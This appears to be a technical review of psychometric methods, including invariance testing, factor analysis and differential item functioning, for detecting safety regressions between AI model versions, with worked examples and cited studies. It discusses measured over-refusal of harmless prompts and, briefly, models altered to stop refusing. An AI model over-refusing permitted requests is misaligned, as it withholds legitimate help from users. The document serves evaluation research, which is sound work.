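A test that fails at one level can still be useful. Under partial invariance, the analyst estimates separate parameters in each group for the items that behave differently, and uses the remaining items to compare trait levels. *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (2026) does this for a questionnaire in two languages, in which two questions worked differently in the English form. Giving those questions separate parameters for each language left the estimates for the other questions essentially unchanged, which suggests that the problem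 was confined to those two.

In the running example, the new version improved from 900 to 926 safe responses out of 1,000 but fell from 54 to 46 on the 60 self-harm prompts. Suppose all the prompts have equal difficulty and a discrimination of 1. A version's level, measured from that common difficulty, is then the natural logarithm of its safe responses divided by its unsafe ones:

| Prompts used | Old version | New version | Change |
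|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 2.20 | 2.53 | +0.33 |
| The 940 others | 2.20 | 2.69 | +0.49 |
| The 60 on self-harm | 2.20 | 1.19 | −1.01 |

If the developer assumes that every prompt is equally difficult for both versions, θ appears to rise by 0.33. Letting the difficulty of the self-harm prompts differ between versions gives a rise of 0.49 and shows that those prompts became about 1.5 units harder for the new version. That increase in difficulty is the regression a safety tester is looking for, although a survey researcher would treat those prompts as a nuisance to remove.

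The developer cannot determine from the arithmetic which prompts to free. Freeing the 940 instead would fit the data equally well, but would suggest that the model became less safe by 1.01 while most of the test became easier. The conclusion depends on which prompts are used as anchors, meaning those assumed to behave alike in both versions.

### Is there one level of safety to compare?

All of this assumes that the analyst has chosen the right number of traits, or factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected a single trait for their eight safety tests because one factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, against 69% for two and 77% for three. The RMSEA with one factor was 0.32, far above the usual limit of 0.06 for a close fit. The CFI was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three, just above the customary minimum of 0.95.

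They are more confident that there are several traits than that there are three, and describe "at least two" as the robust conclusion. One of their criteria favoured two factors, and the RMSEA never reached a close fit. They also fitted models directly to about 5,000 individual items and checked how well each model predicted the results of language models left out of the fitting. Adding a second dimension improved the predictions a great deal, a third about half as much, and a fourth much less.

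The third factor, contextual harm, seems the least well supported. It is based on two tests, AdvBench and a set of health prompts called Health-ORSC. AdvBench consists of openly harmful requests, much like HarmBench, yet the analysis grouped it with the health prompts. These are the only two of the eight tests that use simple string matching to judge replies, while all four tests in the refusal group use language models as judges. The factors could therefore partly reflect scoring methods. The finding about over-refusal is better supported, because a shared judge can't easily explain why models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones.

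Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They infer that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. They put 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages, to 61 configurations of commercial models and collected ten replies per prompt. They then used factor analysis to find separate patterns of variation in the results and measure the size of each, called its eigenvalue. The largest pattern was 7.37 times the size of the next, above the ratio of 3 that they required before treating safety as one dimension. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

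Both results can be true because the two studies sampled different items. Every prompt in Zhang and colleagues' main dataset came from a collection of harmful requests, and refusal always counted as safe. They included no test of over-refusal or truthfulness, so they could not have detected those traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar unity between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both cover the refusal of harmful requests. Such refusal may well be a single trait that makes up only part of safety.

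The sample of models also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations came from only 16 models, most of them run at several randomness settings. Estimates of θ typically differed by 0.04 between two configurations of the same model, compared with 0.47 between configurations of different models with similar failure rates. Sixteen of the configurations were of Grok, and some of those failed far more often than anything else in the study. Such a large contrast between one family and the rest can make a single dimension dominate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues based their factor analysis on 134 models from many developers, which makes other differences easier to detect.

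Small samples of models can also produce apparent trade-offs by chance. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), one test asked models to recognise harmless behaviour in records of AI agents, and another tested whether they would carry out harmful tasks. Among the first seven models, those that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other (correlation −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal is much less likely to be due to chance because it is based on 134 models.

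A test with one dominant dimension can also contain smaller patterns that don't follow it. A ratio of 7.37 means that the second-largest pattern is about 14% the size of the largest, and on XSafety it is 30%. A developer can reasonably ignore such a pattern when ranking models by general willingness to refuse, but not when looking for a regression on self-harm prompts, because the regression might lie in that smaller pattern.

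For agents, even a loose common ranking across safety tests is hard to find. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 12 models on four tests using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for complete agreement. W was 0.10, no better than chance. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on two of the tests and the safest on another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) estimated how reliably a composite of four tests, covering bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy, would rank six leading models. The estimate was 0.25 out of 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to rule out a common level of safety across the tests, but the result doesn't support basing a release decision on the composite.

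### Categories that change meaning between tests

Splitting safety into categories doesn't solve the problem if the same label covers different things in different tests. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) compared five tests that all draw their categories from the usage policies of major AI companies. They gave 13 models the prompts from each test and scored every reply with all five tests' scoring methods.

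If "privacy" means one thing, two tests of privacy should rank models more similarly than a test of privacy and a test of fraud that share the same designer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found this pattern in only four of ten categories, and by small margins:

| Category | Same category, different tests | Different categories, same test |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
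| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The numbers are average rank correlations. In the right-hand column, models that do well on one category of a test tend to do well on the others, which resembles Zhang and colleagues' result. But the middle column shows that some of this agreement comes from the test itself, because prompts written in one style and scored by one judge produce similar rankings whatever their subject. The sample may also contribute, since three of the 13 models were variants altered to stop them refusing, and such extreme models raise almost every correlation.

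The judge had a particularly large effect. For one set of prompts, its own scoring method marked almost every reply unsafe, while another method marked about 12% of the same replies unsafe. Across the study, changing the scoring method typically changed the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. This held for 8 of the 13 models, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample was small. A developer comparing two versions can avoid the most obvious error by using the same prompts and judge for both, but the judge may still treat the two versions' styles of reply differently.

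### Treating two dimensions as one

Suppose a test has 80 items on refusal and 20 on truthfulness, all with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The old version has a level of 1 on both traits. The new version is stricter, at 1.5, but less truthful, at −0.5.

| | Refusal items passed | Truthfulness items passed | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 81.8% − 8.7 = 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
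| New version | 81.8% | 37.8% | 73.0% |

The new version gained 8.7 percentage points on the refusal items, as the table shows. That gain almost exactly offsets the much larger fall on truthfulness, so neither change shows in the total.

A statistical model with a single trait would place both versions at about θ = 1 and predict that each passes 73% of the truthfulness items. The new version passes 38%, so a test for item bias would flag all 20 truthfulness items as unusually hard for it. But each item has the same difficulty and discrimination for both versions, and only the balance between the two traits has shifted.

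If 20 items had become harder for reasons specific to those items, a developer would examine them. If truthfulness has fallen, the same fault will probably appear on questions outside the test. Scoring the two traits separately helps to distinguish these cases, because the apparent bias disappears if a change in the traits fully explains it.

A survey about military uses of AI shows something similar in real data. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) tests invariance across nine countries, first treating support for military AI as one attitude and then separating lethal from non-lethal uses. These are the CFI values:

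| Level | One attitude | Two attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.982 | 0.987 |
| Metric | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| Scalar | 0.965 | 0.977 |
| Strict | 0.940 | 0.958 |

In a model with one attitude, the CFI drops by 0.015 at the scalar level, and the scale fails the usual rule. In a model with two, the CFI drops by 0.009, and the scale narrowly passes. An analyst who assumed one attitude would have concluded that people in different countries answered the questions differently, but part of the difference was in their attitudes to lethal weapons.

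Averaging tests whose scores tend to move in opposite directions causes a related problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined two tests of refusal with OR-Bench-Hard, the over-refusal test. The three sets of scores had an average correlation of −0.18, so they partly cancelled out. Reversing the sign of OR-Bench-Hard raised the average correlation to 0.78. The reversed composite consistently measures strictness, so a model can get a top score by refusing everything. A developer who wants to avoid both harm and needless refusals has to report the two separately or decide openly how many needless refusals to accept for each harm avoided.

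### Invariance over prompts

The wording and format around a test item can affect a model's answer as much as the item itself. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites experiments in which trivial variations, such as different labels for the answer options, made models change their answers more than 70% of the time. A new format can distort a comparison between two versions if it affects one version's score more than the other's, rather than lowering both equally.

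Gringras found that the same change in a test's set-up can affect models very differently. One experiment used a program that splits a task into parts, has the model answer each part and then combines the results. On the same test of sycophancy, the program lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, partly because it removed the multiple-choice options from most of the parts. Any comparison of the two models' safety scores would therefore depend heavily on the set-up.

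The size of a regression between successive versions can also depend on the prompt configuration. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 handled single harmful requests worse than Fable 5, but on Anthropic's website the two did about equally well. The website scores' limited room to fall doesn't fully explain this difference. Without a system prompt, the ratio of safe to unsafe replies fell by a factor of about 1.8. The same drop on the website would have raised unsafe replies from 0.46% to about 0.82%, but Anthropic measured 0.47%, with a margin of error of 0.08 percentage points.

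One response is to treat each prompt configuration as a group and test for invariance across the groups. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, does this for five downloadable models and 6,005 configurations. Scores depended strongly on the prompt, some models were more sensitive than others, and a small set of tasks showed task-specific shifts in difficulty. A developer could similarly run both versions under the same set of system prompts and formats, then check whether the gap between their scores stays the same across configurations.

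Results are harder to interpret than those of a school test, where rewording a question does not change the pupil. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) points out that a prompt measures a language model and also helps determine which persona answers. A system prompt that tells the model to act as a nurse may make the self-harm questions easier or the persona more careful. Results under that prompt alone can't distinguish the two effects. For a release decision, it may be enough to know that the new version does worse under the prompts customers use.

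### Do human-style traits apply to models?

Some researchers doubt that trait scores for language models mean anything. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a model a human personality test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. They argue that a test designed for people must pass invariance checks before anyone interprets a model's score as they would a person's.

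In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave 244 models a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, and four of the five traits were so closely correlated that they merged into one. The questionnaire therefore fails at the configural level, meaning that its questions don't group into the same traits for models as for people, so comparing a model's score for, say, extraversion with a person's would be meaningless.

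Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, checked whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour. They gave 17 models standard tests of sexism, racism and morality, then had them write reference letters, recommend neighbourhoods and advise on dilemmas. The scores did not match the behaviour, and for sexism and racism some correlations were negative. A model that rejects sexist statements can still describe male and female candidates in stereotyped terms.

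This criticism applies more to tests that ask a model to label a prompt as safe or unsafe than to tests that score its replies to realistic requests, which measure the behaviour directly. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to build tests for AI systems and use the systems' own responses to establish what those tests measure, which is roughly what Fonseca Rivera and colleagues began to do. Sühr and colleagues don't object to latent traits as such.

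A harder objection is that a different sample of models might produce different factors. Jung and colleagues chose not to use factor analysis because it is unclear what would count as a proper sample of language models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' collection of 192 models includes 36 from Alibaba's Qwen line, many of them closely related.

Even a perfect sample would show only how models differ from one another. Taller adults tend to weigh more, but an adult who gains weight does not grow taller. Similarly, refusal and over-refusal may rise together across 134 models even if a developer can train a new version to refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. To find out which traits change together during updates, researchers would need item-level results from many pairs of successive versions.

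## How do tests for differential item functioning find the behaviours that changed?

Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) compare respondents from the two versions that have the same overall level of safety. If the new version's respondents still pass a prompt less often, the test flags that prompt. A flag means only that the prompt became harder relative to the rest of the test. The new version may respond safely to a flagged prompt more often than the old one did, and a version that got worse at everything may raise no flags.

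Researchers have used these tests to compare languages, developers and release periods, and to compare chatbots with people. No published study appears to have used them to compare successive versions of a model on safety prompts.

### Matching respondents by score

The Mantel–Haenszel procedure comes from medical statistics and needs only counts, but it needs many respondents in each group. Suppose the developer tests 100 configurations of each version, each with a different system prompt or settings, and assume for now that configurations of one model can serve as separate respondents. The developer sorts all 200 into two bands by total score, then counts the results on one prompt about self-harm:

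| Score band | Old, safe | Old, unsafe | New, safe | New, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 | 24 | 16 | 24 |
| High | 36 | 4 | 48 | 12 |
| Both | 72 | 28 | 64 | 36 |

The overall pass rate on this prompt fell from 72% to 64%. Among configurations with similar scores it fell further, from 60% to 40% in the low band and from 90% to 80% in the high band. The overall fall is smaller because 60 of the new configurations are in the high band, where pass rates are higher, compared with 40 of the old ones.

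The procedure measures the gap in odds, the number of safe responses per unsafe one. In the low band the odds were 36/24 = 1.5 for the old version and 16/24 = 0.67 for the new one, a ratio of 2.25. In the high band they were 9 and 4, which also gives 2.25. The bands would rarely agree so neatly in practice, so the procedure combines them into a common odds ratio, where N is the number of configurations in a band:

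α = Σ(old safe × new unsafe / N) / Σ(old unsafe × new safe / N)

= (8.64 + 4.32) / (3.84 + 1.92) = 2.25

To test for significance, the developer works out how many safe responses the old version would have had if the version made no difference. The old configurations make up 60% of the low band, which had 52 safe responses, and 40% of the high band, which had 84. Their expected share is therefore 31.2 + 33.6 = 64.8, but they had 72. The test statistic is

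χ² = (|72 − 64.8| − 0.5)² / 9.31 = 4.82

where 9.31 is the variance of the count if nothing has changed. Chance alone would produce a value this large about 3% of the time.

The testing organisation ETS converts the odds ratio to a scale of its own, called delta:

−2.35 × ln(2.25) = −1.91

The minus sign means the prompt is harder for the new version. Ignoring the sign, ETS treats values below 1 as negligible (class A) and values of 1.5 or more as large (class C) if they are also significantly greater than 1. Here the standard error is about 0.8, so the developer can't be confident that the true value exceeds 1, and the prompt falls into the middle class, B.

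These classes suit school tests better than safety tests. An odds ratio of 1.5 gives a delta of −0.95, which is negligible under the ETS rule. But if a prompt used to draw an unsafe reply 1% of the time, the same ratio raises that rate to 1.5%, a 50% increase in unsafe replies.

### Gaps that vary with the score

Mantel–Haenszel estimates one odds ratio for all the bands, so it can miss a change that helps some configurations and harms others. If the low band's results stay the same but, in the high band, 32 of the 40 old configurations pass (80%) and 54 of the 60 new ones do (90%), then the less careful configurations have become much worse and the more careful ones have improved. Yet the statistic drops to 0.40, which is no evidence of any change.

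Psychometricians call this non-uniform DIF, and the usual way to detect it is logistic regression. Pokropek and Pokropek (2021), in *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications*, set out the standard equation:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S × G)

P is the chance of passing the item, S is the total score, and G is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. The tester fits the equation three times, first with the score alone, then adding the version, then adding the product of the two. If adding the version improves the fit by more than chance would, the item shows uniform DIF, a gap between the versions that is the same size (in log odds) at every score. If adding the product improves the fit further, the gap depends on the score.

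With S set to 0 for the low band and 1 for the high band, the original table gives β₂ = −0.81, which is −ln(2.25), and β₃ = 0. The altered table gives β₃ = 1.62 (p ≈ 0.02), so logistic regression detects the change that Mantel–Haenszel missed.

A safety regression could plausibly take this form, since Claude Fable 5.1's decline on single harmful requests nearly disappeared under Anthropic's system prompt. A developer who tested many system prompts might find a wide gap between versions under the weakest prompts and none under the strictest.

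Both procedures test one item at a time, so a long test needs a correction for false alarms, such as controlling the false discovery rate. Testing related prompts as a group can also help. SIBTEST compares the two versions' expected scores on a bundle of items, such as the 60 self-harm prompts, after matching respondents on the other items. A small shift in the same direction on all 60 might be too weak to detect on any single prompt but detectable across the bundle.

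### Comparing the items' curves

The total score is an imperfect basis for matching. In *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of these methods, Wallin and Huang (2026) explain that the total score contains all the information about θ in the responses only if all items discriminate equally. If they don't, respondents with equal scores can have different trait levels, and the mismatch can look like DIF. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that safety items differ widely in discrimination.

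Procedures based on item response theory instead match respondents on an estimate of θ and compare each item's difficulty b and discrimination a between the versions. DIF is uniform if only b changes and non-uniform if a changes.

Lord's chi-square test asks whether the item's parameters differ by more than their estimation errors allow. For difficulty alone, the statistic is

(b_new − b_old)² / (SE_new² + SE_old²)

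If b rises from 0 to 0.6 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the squared difference divided by the sum of the squared standard errors is 0.36/0.08 = 4.5, which gives p ≈ 0.03. The full test combines the differences in a and b, allowing for the correlation between their errors.

The likelihood-ratio test, described above for whole sets of loadings and intercepts, also works on single items. The analyst fits the data once with the item's a and b equal in both versions and once with separate values, then checks whether the separate values improve the fit enough to justify two extra parameters. This takes longer because each item needs its own pair of fits.

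More detailed statistical models need more data. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. They used only Mantel–Haenszel and a form of logistic regression, because they couldn't show that groups so small would support separate item parameters. Shifts can also be hard to detect when items are too easy for the models being tested. Pokropek and Pokropek cite simulations in which one common check rarely detected a shift if the respondents' trait levels were far from the item's difficulty. Many safety tests have this problem. Stewart and colleagues had to set aside three of the four refusal tests they considered, because the models passed between 92% and 94% of the items on average.

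### Flagged items that improved

All these procedures measure change relative to the rest of the test. Take an item with a discrimination of 1 and an initial difficulty of 0, and an old version with θ = 0, so that it passes half the time:

| New θ | New b | Pass rate | DIF? | Decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% → 73% | No | No |
| 1 | 0.6 | 50% → 60% | Yes, harder | No |
| 1 | 1.5 | 50% → 38% | Yes, harder | Yes |
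| −1 | 0 | 50% → 27% | No | Yes |
| −1 | −0.6 | 50% → 40% | Yes, easier | Yes |

As long as the discrimination stays the same, the pass rate falls only if b rises by more than θ does. In the second row, the item's pass rate rose by only 10 points when the general trend predicted 23, so a sensitive enough test would flag it even though nobody would be worse off. The fourth row shows a general decline, which lowers every pass rate without causing any DIF. In the last row, the item got easier relative to the rest, but the model still failed it more often than before.

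The Mantel–Haenszel example works the same way. If 90 of the new configurations had been in the high band instead of 60, and the pass rates within each band had stayed the same, the overall rate would have risen from 72% to 76%, but the odds ratio would still have been 2.25.

Stewart and colleagues found a clear real case of a large difference without DIF. On HarmBench, commercial models accessed through a company's service passed 77.6% of the items on average, and models with downloadable parameters passed 50.7%. Yet not one of the 398 items was flagged when they compared models with similar estimated levels. (Their threshold was strict, so it may have missed some smaller shifts.)

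The developer in the running example therefore needs two results for each prompt or category. The paired comparison shows whether safe responses fell, and the DIF test shows whether they fell further than the general trend predicts. Both are true of the self-harm prompts, because their difficulty rose by about 1.5 while θ rose by only 0.49. If safe responses fell on a prompt that the DIF test did not flag, the fall is part of a general decline, which the aggregate score should reveal. A flagged prompt on which safe responses did not fall has failed to keep up with the rest, and the developer can usually give it lower priority when deciding whether to release the model.

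### Why the result depends on an anchor

In the item response model, the chance of passing depends on the difference θ − b. If the new version's θ and the difficulty b of every prompt both rose by 0.5, each chance of passing would stay the same, so no amount of data could distinguish this case from one in which neither had changed. The analyst therefore has to fix the scale by assumption, usually by choosing anchor items.

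Wallin and Huang show what a bad choice does, with five equally discriminating items. Three work identically in both groups, and the other two are easier for the second group, by 0.6 and 0.8 in log odds. If the analyst takes the fifth item as the anchor, the estimates become:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shift (positive = easier) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
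| Estimate with item 5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

The estimated average θ of the second group also rises by 0.8, so the two rows predict identical responses and the wrong row fits the data as well as the correct one. In a comparison of versions, items 4 and 5 might be requests for malicious code that the developer trained the new version to refuse. Using one of them as the anchor would make three unchanged prompts look like regressions.

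Some conclusions hold even with a bad anchor. Items 1 and 5 moved apart by 0.8 in both rows, although that comparison can't show which of them moved. Pass rates also don't depend on the anchor, so a bad one can mislead a developer about why a prompt's pass rate changed, but not about whether it changed.

### How analysts choose anchors

A school testing service can often use questions that have worked well for years as anchors, but no prompt is as safe a choice for language models, because an update can change responses even to prompts it wasn't meant to affect. The new version may also have been trained on old published prompts. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) treats such a prompt as a failed anchor. Newer models are both more capable and more likely to have been trained on it, so a comparison by release date mixes the two effects.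 The paper's remedy is to give each model the original wording and a paraphrase, because memorisation should help only with the original.

Analysts who don't know which items are stable have to infer this from the responses. Matching on the total score implicitly uses every item as an anchor. Matching on the rest score, which is the total without the item under study, stops that item from influencing its own match but still includes any other items that have shifted.

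As a simplified example, suppose the old version passes each of ten prompts 80% of the time. The new version has the same θ, but four of the prompts have become harder for it, and it passes those only 50% of the time. Its average over all ten is 68%, so matching on total score pairs it with weaker configurations of the old version, which pass each prompt 68% of the time. The new version then seems 18 points worse on the four harder prompts, instead of the true 30, and 12 points better on the six that didn't change.

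Purification tries to correct this. The analyst removes the items with the strongest signs of DIF from the matching score, matches the respondents again, retests every item, and repeats until the list stops changing. In the example, removing the four harder prompts gives the right answer. If eight of the ten had become harder, however, the same procedure would give the wrong one:

| Prompts that became harder | Matching score | Gap on unchanged prompts | Gap on harder prompts |
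|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | All ten | +12 | −18 |
| 4 of 10 | After purification | 0 | −30 |
| 8 of 10 | All ten | +24 | −6 |
| 8 of 10 | After purification | +30 | 0 |

If eight prompts have become harder and two haven't changed, the two unchanged ones stand out, so purification removes them and uses the eight as anchors. The developer would then conclude that the model had improved on two prompts and regressed on none. Wallin and Huang warn that even when the procedure converges on a set of anchors, this doesn't prove that those items are stable.

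Newer methods don't need a separate anchor set, but they rely on a similar assumption, that most items stayed the same. One method chooses the scale that minimises the total size of the shifts. When the items discriminate equally well, this means treating the median shift as zero. That gives the correct answer in Wallin and Huang's five-item example because three of the items didn't move. If three had moved in the same direction, the answer would have been wrong. Other methods add a penalty that pushes small shifts to exactly zero, or start from the expectation that most shifts are slight. None of these methods can confirm from the responses alone that the assumption holds.

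Ordinary p-values are also unreliable, because the analysis uses the same data to choose the anchors and to test the other items. Wallin and Huang recommend repeating the analysis with several plausible sets of anchors and checking whether the same items still show DIF.

### When many items change at once

Zhang and colleagues needed anchor prompts for their ten-language safety study. Purification left none, because almost every prompt shifted in at least one language. They instead excluded prompts that drew safe responses less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, applied Lord's test between English and each other language, and kept the 40 prompts with the lowest average values as anchors. Purification might work better for comparing two model versions, because that involves only two groups.

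The method was checked on simulated data, where the shifted prompts were known, by counting how many of the 40 prompts chosen as anchors had shifted. Each shift was 0.46 units of difficulty, which moves a pass rate of 50% by about 11 percentage points.

| Prompts that shifted | Bad anchors, equal numbers easier and harder | Bad anchors, all harder |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
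| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% |

Shifts in both directions did little harm, even when they affected half the prompts. But when the shifts made half the prompts harder, the method did worse than picking 40 prompts at random, which would have given about 50% bad anchors.

That result is a problem for comparing versions, because refusal can change almost entirely in one direction, as it did across the Claude Opus versions that Weidener and colleagues tested. If an update makes more than half of a safety test easier, DIF tests may flag only the prompts that didn't improve. If it makes more than half harder, they may flag the wrong prompts, but the aggregate score will probably fall, which would reveal the regression. DIF tests are most useful when a regression is narrow and results on the other prompts are stable.

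The simulation suggests that moderate shifts are easy to miss even with good anchors. Zhang and colleagues' rule caught between 32% and 40% of the shifted prompts and wrongly flagged about 11% of the others. The rule required an estimated shift of more than 0.5, slightly above the true shift, so a lower minimum might have caught more.

### DIF between languages

Languages are the best-studied case, and they are convenient to study because the same models can answer every translation. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates a language's general difficulty from the additional difficulty of each prompt in that language. After allowing for general difficulty, 44% of the prompts outside the anchor set were harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Prompts about theft and weapons shifted more than those about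 discrimination.

Some of the items with the largest shifts were faulty. In one translation, a request to hot-wire a car had become a request to warm it. Six of the 50 most extreme shifts involved severe mistranslations. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the shifts, and native speakers found cultural or conceptual differences in 12 of 30 extreme cases with perfect translations. The estimates were fairly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.90 between two halves of the data.

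Mantel–Haenszel worked badly on the same data. It gave no result for about a third of the prompt-language combinations, because some score bands had too few responses. Nearly all the rest fell into ETS's class C, because the differences between whole languages were much larger than those the classes were designed for. This should be less of a problem when comparing two similar versions, but a safety test that both versions nearly always pass would also leave many table cells empty.

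Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, studied translated ability tests using just over 100 small downloadable models. Of the items they tested, 48.3% showed DIF relative to English on a set of school mathematics problems in ten other languages, and 31.8% did on a general knowledge test in six languages. The average shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 units of difficulty, respectively. Among flagged items, that amounts to a change of about 38 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

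The anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. This choice is reasonable if the shifts go in both directions, but with so many items affected, a common shift in one direction could have distorted the scale. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the finding that translation changes some items far more than others.

### DIF between developers

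The application closest to a safety release is Stewart and colleagues' comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal level. To set a threshold, they simulated 5,000 sets of responses with no differences between developers and recorded the largest statistic in each set. They flagged an item only if its statistic exceeded 95% of those maximums, which keeps the chance of any false flag on the whole test at about 5%.

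When Stewart and colleagues matched the two developers' models on a single refusal level, the models differed on 13 items by the Mantel–Haenszel test and 17 by logistic regression. But HarmBench mixes direct harmful requests, requests placed in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When they matched the models separately within each type, the totals fell to 1 and 2. Most of the apparent differential item functioning may have come from treating several traits as one.

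They do not conclude that the developers' models behave alike, because matching within a type can also hide real differences. A developer comparing versions faces the same problem. If the developer in the running example matched configurations only on their self-harm scores, the fall from 54 to 46 safe responses would appear as a lower level of self-harm safety, and no single prompt would stand out. Matching on the other 940 prompts would show the whole category getting harder. A developer should look at both results, together with the category's own pass rate.

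The models within each group were also related. Twenty-one models from one company share much of their training, so they provide less evidence than 21 unrelated models would. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the number of flags under the single score.

### DIF between people and chatbots

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compared six chatbots with students on a school chemistry test and the quantitative part of a university entrance exam. Each chatbot took the tests 20 times. The Mantel–Haenszel test flagged 46 of the 62 questions. Logistic regression, with an added requirement that the effect be reasonably large, flagged 20. Two chemistry experts examined the flagged questions and found that the chatbots did better than equally able students where the answer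 followed from formal rules, and worse where it depended on reading a diagram or a subtle phrase.

Zeinfeld and colleagues also checked for false alarms by repeating the analysis 50 times with random samples of students in place of the chatbots, so that any flag had to be a mistake. They conclude that Mantel–Haenszel is too noisy to use alone. Their counts support this less than Zeinfeld and colleagues suggest, because its false flags make up about 3% of all the statistical tests, which is below the 5% that the threshold allows. On the chemistry test, logistic regression produced about as many false flags, mostly on three questions that correlated poorly with the rest of the test.

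A more serious discrepancy is that both methods flagged the same 20 questions but disagreed about the direction of the difference on every one. On one chemistry question, 92% of the chatbots' answers and 43% of the students' were correct. The question favoured chatbots according to logistic regression, but students according to Mantel–Haenszel. Some reversals are possible after matching, but 20 out of 20 looks more like the two groups were swapped in one of the analyses. A developer who made the same mistake would report regressions as improvements, so anyone using these methods should compare the direction of each flag with the raw pass rates.

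### DIF between versions

Several studies have come close to testing for DIF between successive versions. Zeinfeld and colleagues had an older and a newer model from each of three companies, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but pooled all six and compared them with people. They mention using DIF to track AI progress as future work. Fan and colleagues compared successive versions, but analysed total scores rather than results on matched items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for unannounced changes to models by checking for shifts in θ and unusual response patterns, but did not look for items that had changed.

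The study with the closest design measures programming ability. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 models, some released before September 2024 and some after, on 1,055 competition problems. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model that month. The study estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, which served as the anchors. Newer models did better on hard problems than this ability predicted, by about 0.40 in log odds, which is enough to raise the share of hard problems solved from about 18% to 25%.

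The study also shows that ordinary progress can easily resemble DIF. In a separate set of tasks for AI agents, newer models' gains seemed to be shifting towards harder tasks, but a statistical model with a single rising ability and no DIF reproduced most of the pattern. Newer models already solved nearly all the easy tasks, so only the hard ones left room for improvement. On the programming problems, Meng and colleagues couldn't reliably estimate the shift and the hard problems' discrimination together, and the estimated shift changed sign depending on where the calculation started. They therefore fixed the discrimination at a range of values, and the shift remained positive even at the most conservative one.

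Their two groups contained 14 and 52 models from many companies, so the result describes a period rather than an update to any one model. Stewart and colleagues required at least eight models per developer before making a comparison, but a developer deciding whether to release an update has only one old version and one new one.

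## How can these methods work with only two versions to compare?

The methods can work if the tester uses many other models to establish how models normally respond to each prompt, then looks for prompts on which the new version departs from that pattern. The other models are needed because psychometricians designed DIF tests for large groups of people, and an update has only two respondents, the old version and the new one. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an online English exam with hundreds of thousands of examinees every quarter.

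The Mantel–Haenszel example avoided this shortage by assuming that 100 configurations of each version could serve as separate respondents. A tester could also use repeated runs or whole generations of models as the respondents in each group. These substitutes either add little information or measure something other than the difference between the two versions.

### Repeated runs as respondents

Running each version 100 times doesn't create two groups of 100 respondents. All runs of one version have the same θ, so their total scores differ only by chance. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that querying a fixed model again may reduce the noise in its results but doesn't add independent respondents.

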